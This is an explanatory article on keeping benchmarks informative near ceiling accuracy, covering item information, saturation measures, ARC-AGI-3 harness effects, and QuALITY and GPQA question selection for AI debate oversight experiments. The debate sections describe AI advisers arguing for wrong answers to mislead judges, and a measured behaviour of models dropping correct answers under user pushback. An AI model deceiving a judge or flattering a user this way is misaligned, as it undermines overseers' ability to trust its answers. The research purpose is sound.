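# Designing benchmark questions that stay challenging when models already exceed 90 percent accuracy

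## Why scores near the ceiling hide what models do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A model's accuracy is the share of items, usually questions, on which its answer matches the answer key, the designers' list of correct answers. Answer keys contain mistakes, called label errors, that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A few label errors matter little when models get half the questions right, but when models get 97 percent right, label errors may account for most of the remaining 3 percent.

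Models now approach the ceiling quickly. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts how long two well-known tests lasted before some model scored 80 percent. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam released in September 2020, lasted about 31 months. GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder, graduate-level science questions released in November 2023, lasted about 15. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) applies the same threshold to 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their own models. At least one model family had passed 80 percent on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60 percent dated from 2025, the year of the count.

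A ceiling effect is the loss of information when models answer nearly every question correctly, and a floor effect is the same loss when they answer almost none correctly. How much either effect matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Some people run a benchmark to rank models and measure the gaps between them. Others run one to observe a behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects to it. Accuracy is the result when ranking models, but it is closer to an experimental condition when observing behaviour. The level of accuracy that works best for one purpose can be useless for the other.

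### What a question is worth for ranking

The simplest item response model, a tool from the theory of educational testing, gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. How much does one answer reveal about θ? That depends on how steeply p climbs as ability rises, and on how noisy a single right-or-wrong answer is. In this model the slope is p(1 − p), and the variance of the answer is also p(1 − p). The information in an answer is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p) again.

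The information a question provides about a model's ability can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly provides about as much information as five that it has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly. At p = 0.99, the ratio is about 25 to one. The measure is symmetrical, so a question with a 1 percent chance of a correct answer is as uninformative as one with a 99 percent chance.

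*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a more general model with the same shape. It assumes that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading systems, and it lowers the question's value further if the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. It also assumes that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster as its difficulty approaches that level, because fewer experts can write one. Both are assumptions, though the first follows from the arithmetic above.

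Now take two models that score 96 and 95 percent on a test of 500 questions, which is 480 correct answers against 475. If we think of the 500 as a sample from all the questions the designers might have written, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 500] ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The gap of one point is smaller than that, and it would have to exceed about 2.6 points to pass the usual 95 percent test. Someone might object that both models sat the same paper, so only the questions on which they disagree should count. That is right, and it can sharpen the comparison a good deal. But suppose the most favourable case, in which the better model gets everything the other one gets plus five more. The chance of five disagreements all falling on one side, if the models were really equal, is 1 in 16. Even that misses the conventional 1 in 20.

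Near 95 percent accuracy, a designer who relies only on adding questions needs about 3,300 of them to detect a one-point gap. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* gives a similar rule of thumb of at least a few thousand test examples to detect an improvement of 1 percent. The alternative is to make the questions harder. In the item response model, the difference in ability that produces scores of 96 and 95 percent on easy questions produces a gap of almost six points on questions that both models answer correctly about half the time. The noise also grows, but by less, so on 500 questions the gap rises from 0.8 standard errors to about 1.8. Harder questions therefore help a lot, but 500 of them still leave the gap just short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

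Removing easy questions from a benchmark can easily leave too few to compare models reliably. Son and colleagues built KAIO, a benchmark of Korean mathematics problems, by starting with 331 candidates and removing faulty problems and those that somewhat older models could solve. Only 44 remained. The best model, GPT-5, scored 62.8 percent, and the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 52.3. This difference of about ten points does not establish a clear lead, because with 44 questions its standard error, calculated as before, is also about ten points. Son and colleagues ran every model three times, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

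### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Two models that score 82 and 91 percent on a large test are clearly distinguishable, so the 80 percent line is a crude way to decide that a test is used up. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a benchmark is stagnated if the top five models all score about 30 percent, and a new kind of model may well score much higher later. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

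The paper turns the idea into a saturation index between 0 and 1. Take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test of n questions. The standard error of their difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Divide the gap by this error to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE. The index is then

S = exp(−R²)

S is near 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise (R near 0), and practically 0 when the gap is several times the noise. The paper labels an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

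The error formula uses √n where a statistician would expect n, the number of questions. The study's benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and √n reduces the effect of size because with n the largest benchmarks would hardly ever look saturated. If the best and fifth-best scores on 500 questions are 96 and 95 percent, the formula gives an error of 6.2 points, an R of 0.16 and an index of 0.97, which is very high saturation. With n, the same scores give an index of 0.56, which is moderate. When the study compared the two versions on its 60 benchmarks, the order stayed mostly intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks kept the same label. The ranking therefore depends much less on the choice of formula than any count of saturated benchmarks does.

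The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high. Its initial pool was 190 benchmarks from 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, plus widely cited ones from the research literature. It kept text-only tests with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added some to fill gaps. The formula tests only the first half of the definition of saturation. For the second half, the paper uses the best observed score as the ceiling, and it acknowledges that a benchmark can have a high index at low accuracy. Some of the 29 may therefore be stagnated rather than saturated.

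Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5 percent of those more than five years old compared with 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistently associated with the index. Larger tests saturate less. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions, so if two benchmarks have identical top scores, the larger one automatically gets the lower index, though this still reflects a real benefit of size.

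Several popular safeguards made no visible difference. Benchmarks with private test sets, which developers cannot see or train on, were about as saturated as public ones. The 31 tests with open-ended answers did no better than the 28 multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Benchmarks that experts had written or chosen, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

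The paper found no evidence that keeping test sets private helps, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much about private test sets in general. Age confounds most of the other comparisons. Crowdsourced benchmarks, for example, are older on average than expert-curated ones, so their higher saturation partly reflects the years that developers have had to work on them. Benchmarks that have long resisted saturation can also saturate abruptly. The paper lists ARC-AGI, a series of abstract visual puzzles, among the expert-curated tests that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5 percent on its first edition, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series.

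Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral because, if five models score 99 percent on a valid test, perhaps all five can do the task. A five-way tie near the top could be excellent news for a hospital or a bank choosing a model. But the same tie appears when the models differ in ways the test is too small or too shallow to detect, and the score alone does not show whether the models are equally capable or the test has missed their differences.

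### What a question is worth for observing a behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to study how often a model drops a correct answer when the user says, without giving a reason, that it is wrong. On many questions the behaviour cannot occur at all. If the model's first answer was wrong, there was no correct answer to drop. An eligible question is one on which the behaviour could show itself for the model being tested, and the number of cases that the researcher can expect to collect is

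yield = number of questions × share that is eligible × rate of the behaviour on eligible questions

Difficulty pulls the last two terms in opposite directions. As questions get harder, the model starts with fewer correct answers, so fewer questions are eligible. But it is also less sure of the correct answers it does have, and presumably gives them up more readily. Here are invented numbers for 1,000 open-ended questions at each of five levels of difficulty:

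| Accuracy before the objection | Eligible questions | Rate of dropping the answer | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 990 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 90 percent | 900 | 5 percent | 45 |
| 60 percent | 600 | 20 percent | 120 |
| 20 percent | 200 | 35 percent | 70 |
| 2 percent | 20 | 50 percent | 10 |

The easiest and hardest question sets both yield few cases in which the model drops a correct answer. On the easiest set, the model almost always has a correct answer to drop but almost never drops it. On the hardest set, it drops half of its correct answers, but it has only 20, which leaves ten cases. A count of ten has a standard error of about three, so a second model that dropped correct answers 50 percent more often would be hard to tell from the first, and sorting the cases by type would leave two or three of each. With 120 cases, the standard error is about 11, or 9 percent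 of the count.

The peak in this table falls near the middle, where ranking also works best, but it could fall elsewhere. If the model dropped 10 percent of its correct answers regardless of difficulty, the expected cases would be 99, 90, 60, 20 and 2 from the easiest set to the hardest, and the saturated test would be the best of the five. Which questions are eligible also depends on the behaviour. A test of whether a model copies a planted hint can use only questions on which the hint could change the model's answer, and there are very few of these when the model already gets 99 percent right without the hint.

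The formula also shows why a low count is ambiguous. Ten cases out of 1,000 may mean that the model seldom misbehaves or that it seldom had the opportunity. The total alone can't distinguish between the two, but reporting the eligible share and the rate separately can, and it takes no extra work. A large test can partly make up for a low yield, as can asking the same questions repeatedly. Repetition also makes easy questions a stricter test if the model must answer them correctly every time.

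### The advice to start near zero

Designers of ranking benchmarks often hear that models should score as low as possible at launch. The best-known source of this advice is Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported in software projects. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes his view that a benchmark is already dead if the best model starts at 80 percent, and that a good one should start between 0.1 and 10 percent. Press also recommends a "-200%" mindset, which means looking for questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

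There is a case for benchmarks that models mostly fail at first. Models improve within months and benchmarks take a long time to build, so a test with no headroom is obsolete by the time people have adopted it. Low scores can also guide development. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compared a good benchmark to the tests that programmers write before the code that will pass them, which fail at first and show what to work on. His example was SWE-bench, where the leading system then solved 12.5 percent of the tasks and the next one solved 3.8 percent.

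But p(1 − p) is as small when p is near 0 as when it is near 1. If every model has a 1 percent chance on each question, the launch scores barely distinguish the models. The designer gives up information about today's models to gain information about next year's, which is worthwhile only if the questions become answerable at a useful pace. Esposito and Zhang make the same point about items far above the frontier, which all systems may fail alike. Information about next year's models may be no use to someone who wants to observe a behaviour in current ones.

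A second problem comes from the usual way of lowering scores, which is to run a strong model on a pool of candidate questions and keep only those it gets wrong. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 explains how this distorts comparisons between models. Suppose the model gets 70 percent of the pool right and the designer publishes the other 30 percent. That model scores zero on this set by construction. An equally accurate second model whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's should get 70 percent of the published questions right, just as it would on the whole pool. The top score then rises from 0 to 70 percent without any progress in the models.

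Real models share many of their mistakes, as shash42 acknowledges, so the true jump will be smaller. Some of the questions that survive the screen are harder, but others survive only because the first model missed them by chance, and that bad luck won't carry over to later models. Scores on the screened test will then rise faster than ability does. Questions with wrong answer keys are especially likely to survive, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. KAIO's designers screened with models a generation older than those they tested, to avoid penalising particular current models. This is fairer to the tested models, but it doesn't stop scores from rising faster than ability.

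shash42 would replace the low launch score with a different target: the score that a model reaches after somebody has tried hard to raise it. Designers can train a small model on similar questions, or ask a coding agent to look for exploits, and then study how the score went up. In earlier work shash42 and colleagues found that at least half of MMMU Pro, a test meant to require looking at images, could yield to a model that never saw the images. A shortcut like that does no harm while models are failing. It does a great deal of harm later on, when people read the rising scores as progress in vision.

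### ARC-AGI-3, from floor to ceiling in eight months

In ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of the puzzle series, a model plays small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. It has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent as of March 2026.

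That follows Press's advice about as closely as a benchmark can. A near-zero score might mean that the tasks are impossible or broken, so the designers tested them on members of the public who saw each game only once. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people independently beat every environment, and the designers revised or dropped those that proved too difficult. The near-zero scores were therefore due to the models and their test conditions rather than faulty games.

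ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's, too low to be of much use for ranking the models. To learn more, the analysts read 160 replays along with the models' written reasoning, looking at how each attempt went instead of whether it succeeded. This is laborious, but it is a sensible way to study models when their scores are close to zero.

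The test conditions mattered enormously. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes observations to the model, returns the model's actions and controls what the model can remember between turns. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described what happened when the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Part of the apparent inability was forgetting caused by the official harness. It is debatable whether this makes the original score wrong, since managing with limited notes is also an ability, but it was certainly not the ability most readers thought the score measured.

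ARC Prize decided to report scores from two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned against comparing the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent in July, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

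The September results include an example of a ceiling effect. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent under the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent under the adapter. Effort may matter less once a model can remember its own reasoning, or it may matter just as much and the games had become too easy to show it. We can't tell which from the adapter scores. The number of actions has more room to vary, and ARC Prize found that at maximum effort Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

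*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that, by mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. These scores were 0.1 and 7.6 points higher, respectively, than those of its September predecessor on the same benchmark.

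## QuALITY: choosing questions that readers in a hurry get wrong

ARC-AGI-3 used people to show that its games were fair and AI models to show that they were hard. QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test from New York University, used people for both. A question was considered clear if readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer, and hard if readers with only 45 seconds got it wrong. Researchers later used these records to pick questions for experiments on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, because the experiments needed a judge who could not work out the answer alone.

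### Writing and checking the questions

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 questions, each with four answer options, about 381 English texts. The texts average about 5,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most models of the time could process at once. They include 285 stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other nonfiction.

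The 22 writers were freelancers, most with a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each of them read all of it and wrote ten questions. Writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right, and between rounds they saw how both groups had done.

Other projects had instead paid writers to come up with questions that a model would get wrong. Pang and colleagues decided against this because models did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned little from the models' mistakes. They also worried that questions aimed at one model's weaknesses would make a poor test for other models, the distortion that shash42 later described.

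Five annotators answered each question under a time limit. They first read the question and its options without the text, then pressed a button to reveal the text for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search it for keywords. After the text disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer. The ten questions in each batch came from ten different texts, so annotators couldn't get to know a story by answering several questions about it.

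The untimed annotators read the whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it. Three people answered each question in the training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. After each answer, they said whether the question had a single best answer, or was ambiguous or unanswerable. They also rated how much of the text a reader needs to answer it: a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, a third of the text, or most of it. Finally, they picked the best distractor, the wrong option that looked most plausible.

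The answer key follows a majority vote of the untimed annotators and the question's writer. The voted answer differed from the writer's about 4 percent of the time. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most annotators called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. Each remaining question cost $9.10, including the work spent on the discarded ones.

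### The harder half

The HARD subset is the 3,360 questions, half of the total, that most timed annotators got wrong. A hurried reader can miss a question because it depends on a lot of the story, or because it is badly written. The ratings suggest both happen. Individual annotators judged HARD questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for easy questions. They said 81.3 percent of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 73.9 percent of easy questions.

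These differences are small, but Pang and colleagues found a larger one when three people who had not seen the texts before answered 367 of the questions without a time limit. The readers' majority vote matched the answer key on 97.0 percent of the easy questions and 89.1 percent of the HARD ones. Some of the mismatches are presumably label errors and others mistakes by the readers. Anyone who selects questions by the HARD flag alone gets disputed answers more than three times as often as in the easy half.

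Five people are also a small sample. If 60 percent of all hurried readers would answer a question correctly, there is still a 32 percent chance that at most two out of five would do so, which would put the question in the HARD subset by luck.

### Why the judge must not know the answer

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would let a judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does. To test this on questions with known answers, they create the difference in knowledge artificially by having both debaters read a QuALITY story while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and the short quotations the debaters choose to reveal.

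Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the success of a method as the share of the judge's disadvantage that it removes:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy without help)

Suppose a judge answers 90 percent of the questions correctly without help and 92.5 percent with the full text. Even a perfect method could add only 2.5 points. On 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between those two scores is about 2 points, so a perfect method would be hard to distinguish from a useless one. A judge who starts at 48 percent could gain up to 44.5 points. In the yield formula, a question is eligible only if the judge can't already answer it.

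Khan and colleagues had run into this problem in earlier experiments. They had GPT-4 debate itself in front of a GPT-4 judge on ten existing tests, including parts of MMLU, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone. GPT-4 already scored above 70 percent on these tests without help, so the researchers switched to the harder GPQA, on which it scored below 40 percent. That didn't work either, because the debaters knew too little to argue well.

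The questions had to be hard for the judge but easy for the debaters, which is why the story is hidden from the judge. The story's length also helps, because 7,000 tokens of fiction usually contain something a debater can quote in favour of a tempting wrong answer. On many other tests, a model assigned the wrong answer tended to concede, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest.

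### Five rules and an invented question

Khan and colleagues used only the Gutenberg science fiction, where knowledge of the real world is little help. They applied five rules to find questions that were hard enough for a real debate but had clear answers.

In a story about a mining colony, Captain Orla turns away a supply ship that the colony badly needs. Why does she do it?

- A. Fever has broken out in the colony.
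- B. She is hiding the fact that the mine is empty.
- C. The ship is carrying her replacement.
- D. She suspects the pilot of smuggling.

A hurried reader who searches for "ship" finds Orla warning the pilot about a fever, and picks A. Someone who reads the whole story learns that nobody is ill and that Orla has been forging production reports for years, and picks B. Suppose all three untimed annotators choose B and call the question unambiguous, while only one of the five timed annotators chooses B. The writer also marked B, and the context ratings are 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the question passes. The annotators voted A the best distractor, so the debaters will argue for B and A.

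| Rule | What it guards against | How Orla's question could fail |
|---|---|---|
| All untimed annotators chose the correct answer | A wrong answer key, or a text that careful readers understand differently | One careful reader believes the fever is real and picks A |
| Fewer than half of the timed annotators chose it | A question that a quick search can answer | The pilot accuses Orla of hiding an empty mine, and three timed annotators find the line |
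| All untimed annotators called the question answerable and unambiguous | Two answers that are equally good | All three pick B, but one thinks C is just as good |
| The average context rating is at least 1.5 | A debate that one quotation can settle | Orla confesses in one line of her diary, and the ratings are 1, 1 and 2 |
| The writer's answer matches the voted one | A question that the writer and the readers understood differently | All three readers pick B, but the writer had marked C |

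A question can pass the first rule and fail the last. Three annotators can outvote the writer, so the readers may agree unanimously with an answer key that the writer would reject. The first rule is also stricter for development questions, which have five careful readers, than for training questions, which have three. If each reader has a 90 percent chance of being right, all three will be right on 73 percent of training questions, but all five on only 59 percent of development questions.

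The context rule is probably the least reliable. Pang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median was 0.71 for the answers but only 0.12 for the context ratings. The threshold is also low, since a question can pass with ratings of 1, 2 and 2.

GPQA similarly selects questions that experts answer correctly and scientists from other fields get wrong. The experts take the place of QuALITY's careful readers, and the other scientists take the place of its hurried ones.

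### Looser versions of the rules

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier debate experiment, used fewer conditions. It required that all untimed annotators answered correctly, that most timed annotators answered incorrectly, and that the question needed more than a sentence or two of context. It did not require every annotator to call the question unambiguous, or the writer to agree with the vote.

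Some doubtful questions got through. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the marked answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10 percent of the time and probably or definitely wrong another 3 percent, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5 percent of the time. They also attributed 13 percent of the judges' mistakes in debates between people, about three of 24, to bad questions. Khan and colleagues don't list bad questions among the causes of their judges' mistakes. The stricter rules may have helped, although the two teams sorted mistakes differently.

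Researchers have also used the HARD flag in much smaller experiments. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used HARD questions to compare debating instructions selected for persuading a judge with instructions selected for leading the judge to the truth. Accuracy fell less on new questions with the persuasive instructions. The question sets had between three and 100 questions, and in a set of three, a single label error changes the score by 33 percentage points.

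### What the debates showed

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' main experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model without access to the story chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. The experiment mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions. The adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

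| What the judge has | Model judge, percent correct | Human judges, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| A debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | not measured |

With two options, 48 percent is about what guessing would produce, so the model judge had no useful memory of the stories. Debate recovered about 62 percent of the gap between this score and 92.5 percent. Without help, the human judges scored 60 percent, slightly better than chance, as if they had known the answer to one question in five and guessed the rest. That score comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while the scores with an adviser and with a debate come from 47 questions and 953 judgements. The comparison between debate and a single adviser is therefore more reliable than the comparison of either with no help.

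Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive improved the model judge's accuracy, while making advisers more persuasive reduced it. This matters because training with human feedback tends to reward answers that sound convincing.

Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from the New York University debate team. Human judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the sessions with one adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, so debate had no advantage. The questions probably weren't the reason, since debate helped on similar questions when people argued. The judges also didn't know the answers beforehand, since they began 91 percent of the debates with a confidence between 45 and 55 percent. It is more likely that GPT-4 wasn't skilled enough at arguing. It quoted less than half as much of the story as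 people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. As a dishonest adviser, it fooled the judges only 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people.

### Why arguments did not help in 2022

An earlier experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions from a draft of QuALITY and found that arguments did not help readers. Writers who had read a story each wrote a short argument for one of two answers and attached up to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

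Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because their writers worked independently, so neither side answered the other. That may be part of the reason, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in their review of earlier work, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that a two-turn version did not help either. The time limit is another possible explanation, but giving workers 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot runs.

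The judges could also open the story and click on a quotation to see it in context, so they had some way to check for themselves. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only from the debaters. Parrish and colleagues also selected questions differently, keeping a question if its wrong answer had tempted at least three of the five timed annotators, or if more than half of the untimed annotators had voted it the best distractor. This ensures that the wrong answer is tempting, but not that every careful reader accepts the right one.

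The results conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies much of the help came from seeing the right pieces of text. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues gave the model judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because a debater can invent a story in an argument but not in a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because real users of AI would normally get them.

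### What the selection costs

Khan and colleagues used 291 of the 873 HARD questions on Gutenberg stories in the development set, and another 400 of the 1,056 in the training set. That is plenty for model judges, which don't remember earlier debates. A human judge can see only one question per story, because people remember earlier debates and one debate can give away the plot. The two sets contain 204 Gutenberg stories, and Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for all their work with people. The 953 human judgements in the main test are therefore repeated measurements of 47 questions, and they provide less evidence about other questions than 953 judgements of different questions would.

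Using only mid-century science fiction stories keeps out real-world knowledge, but it makes the test unlike a debate about economics or medicine, which would involve evidence from many documents and judges who already had opinions. Requiring unanimous agreement also limits the test, because it removes the arguable questions that people might most want debated.

Cutting four options to two makes debates simpler to run, but it raises a guessing judge's expected accuracy from 25 percent to 50. The gap between guessing and the 92.5 percent ceiling shrinks from 67.5 points to 42.5. The choice of distractor also matters more, but annotators' agreement about the best one was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For human judges, Khan and colleagues read every pair of answers and removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

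The most serious drawback is that the questions are hard only because the judge hasn't read the story. Once the model judge has the text, it gets 92.5 percent right. A supervisor who can't follow a proof or tell whether an experiment was sound has a different problem, which quotations may not solve. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The experiments are good evidence that debate can reveal facts hidden from the judge, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge reason about facts the judge already has.

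### Whether current models still find the questions hard

The best system that Pang and colleagues tested on QuALITY in 2021 scored 55.4 percent with all four answer options. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Laitenberger, Manning and Liu gave GPT-4o the full text and measured 91.2 percent accuracy on the 2,086 development questions. The human score, from a smaller sample, was 93.5 percent.

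In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) tested a model on 179 questions, 115 of them marked HARD. With the full article, the model scored 79.3 percent overall and 78.3 percent on the HARD questions. This result is lower than GPT-4o's earlier score, but the sample is small, and the difference could come from the model, the instructions or the choice of articles.

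The gap between HARD and easy questions is more revealing than the overall score. Singh and Weems's figures imply a score of about 81 percent on the easy questions, three points above the HARD ones. The standard error of that difference is about six points. In 2021, the best system's gap was about 18 points. The HARD flag marks questions that hurried people miss, and it may no longer help much in predicting which questions a model will miss.

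One possible reason is that the best systems of 2021 worked somewhat like the timed annotators. A search program picked out about 300 words that resembled the question, and the model read only those, whereas current models can read the whole story. This can't be the full explanation, because when Singh and Weems gave their model only the five best-matching passages, its score fell to 70.4 percent overall and 68.7 percent on the HARD questions, so accuracy on the easy questions fell almost as much.

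Debate experiments depend on how well a judge does without the text, and the questions have stayed more difficult in that setting. They were always partly guessable. In 2021, a model that saw only the questions and options reached 43.3 percent after training, compared with 25 percent for chance. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scores 39.5 percent without the text. Further training on synthetic text made from the articles raised this to 56.2 percent.

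A judge that had memorised the stories would ruin the experiment. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) still treats QuALITY as material that models have not seen in their initial training. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had likely seen the stories, since they are freely available online. Both views could be nearly right in practice, because a model may have read a story but remember too little of it to answer detailed questions. Khan and colleagues showed this for their judge, which scored 48 percent without the text, but a newer model might remember more. Anyone who reuses the questions needs to repeat this no-text test for each new judge.

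### Debates with nothing hidden

Later researchers have looked for other ways to give debaters an advantage over the judge, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper on how oversight changes with model ability, still includes QuALITY. Its results on QuALITY varied with the ability of the debaters and the judge, but its results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were mostly flat.

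Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld no information from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a second model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Most existing tests were saturated or had unreliable answer keys, so the researchers chose the hardest suitable ones they could find. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, debate worked better than letting the judge hear only from the solver.

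Pairs tended to benefit when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. In the two pairs without a benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not predict which pairs would benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the QuALITY results, in that the judge gains only if somebody in the debate can see something that the judge would miss.

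Carro and colleagues created the disadvantage by choosing the judges as well as the questions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Neither side had a hidden text. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not change significantly with a single adviser.

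The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. Without prompting towards a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Because both models started at about 85 percent, a debate could raise their accuracy by only about 15 points but could lower it by much more.

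## GPQA Diamond: questions that experts answer and other scientists miss

QuALITY's questions are hard for a judge only when the judge can't read the story. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") to be hard even for people who can look up anything. The team included Richard Yuanzhe Pang, who had led the work on QuALITY, and Julian Michael, who ran the debates between people described above. The team also designed GPQA with supervision experiments like those debates in mind.

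### Two experts and three outsiders

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four answer options. Two other specialists in the same field answered and criticised each question. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these outsiders spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34 percent right, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The specialists got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting errors they recognised in retrospect.

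The main set has 448 questions. Diamond consists of the 198 on which both experts chose the answer marked correct and at most one of the three outsiders did. An expert who chose wrongly still counts as agreeing if they later recognised their mistake.

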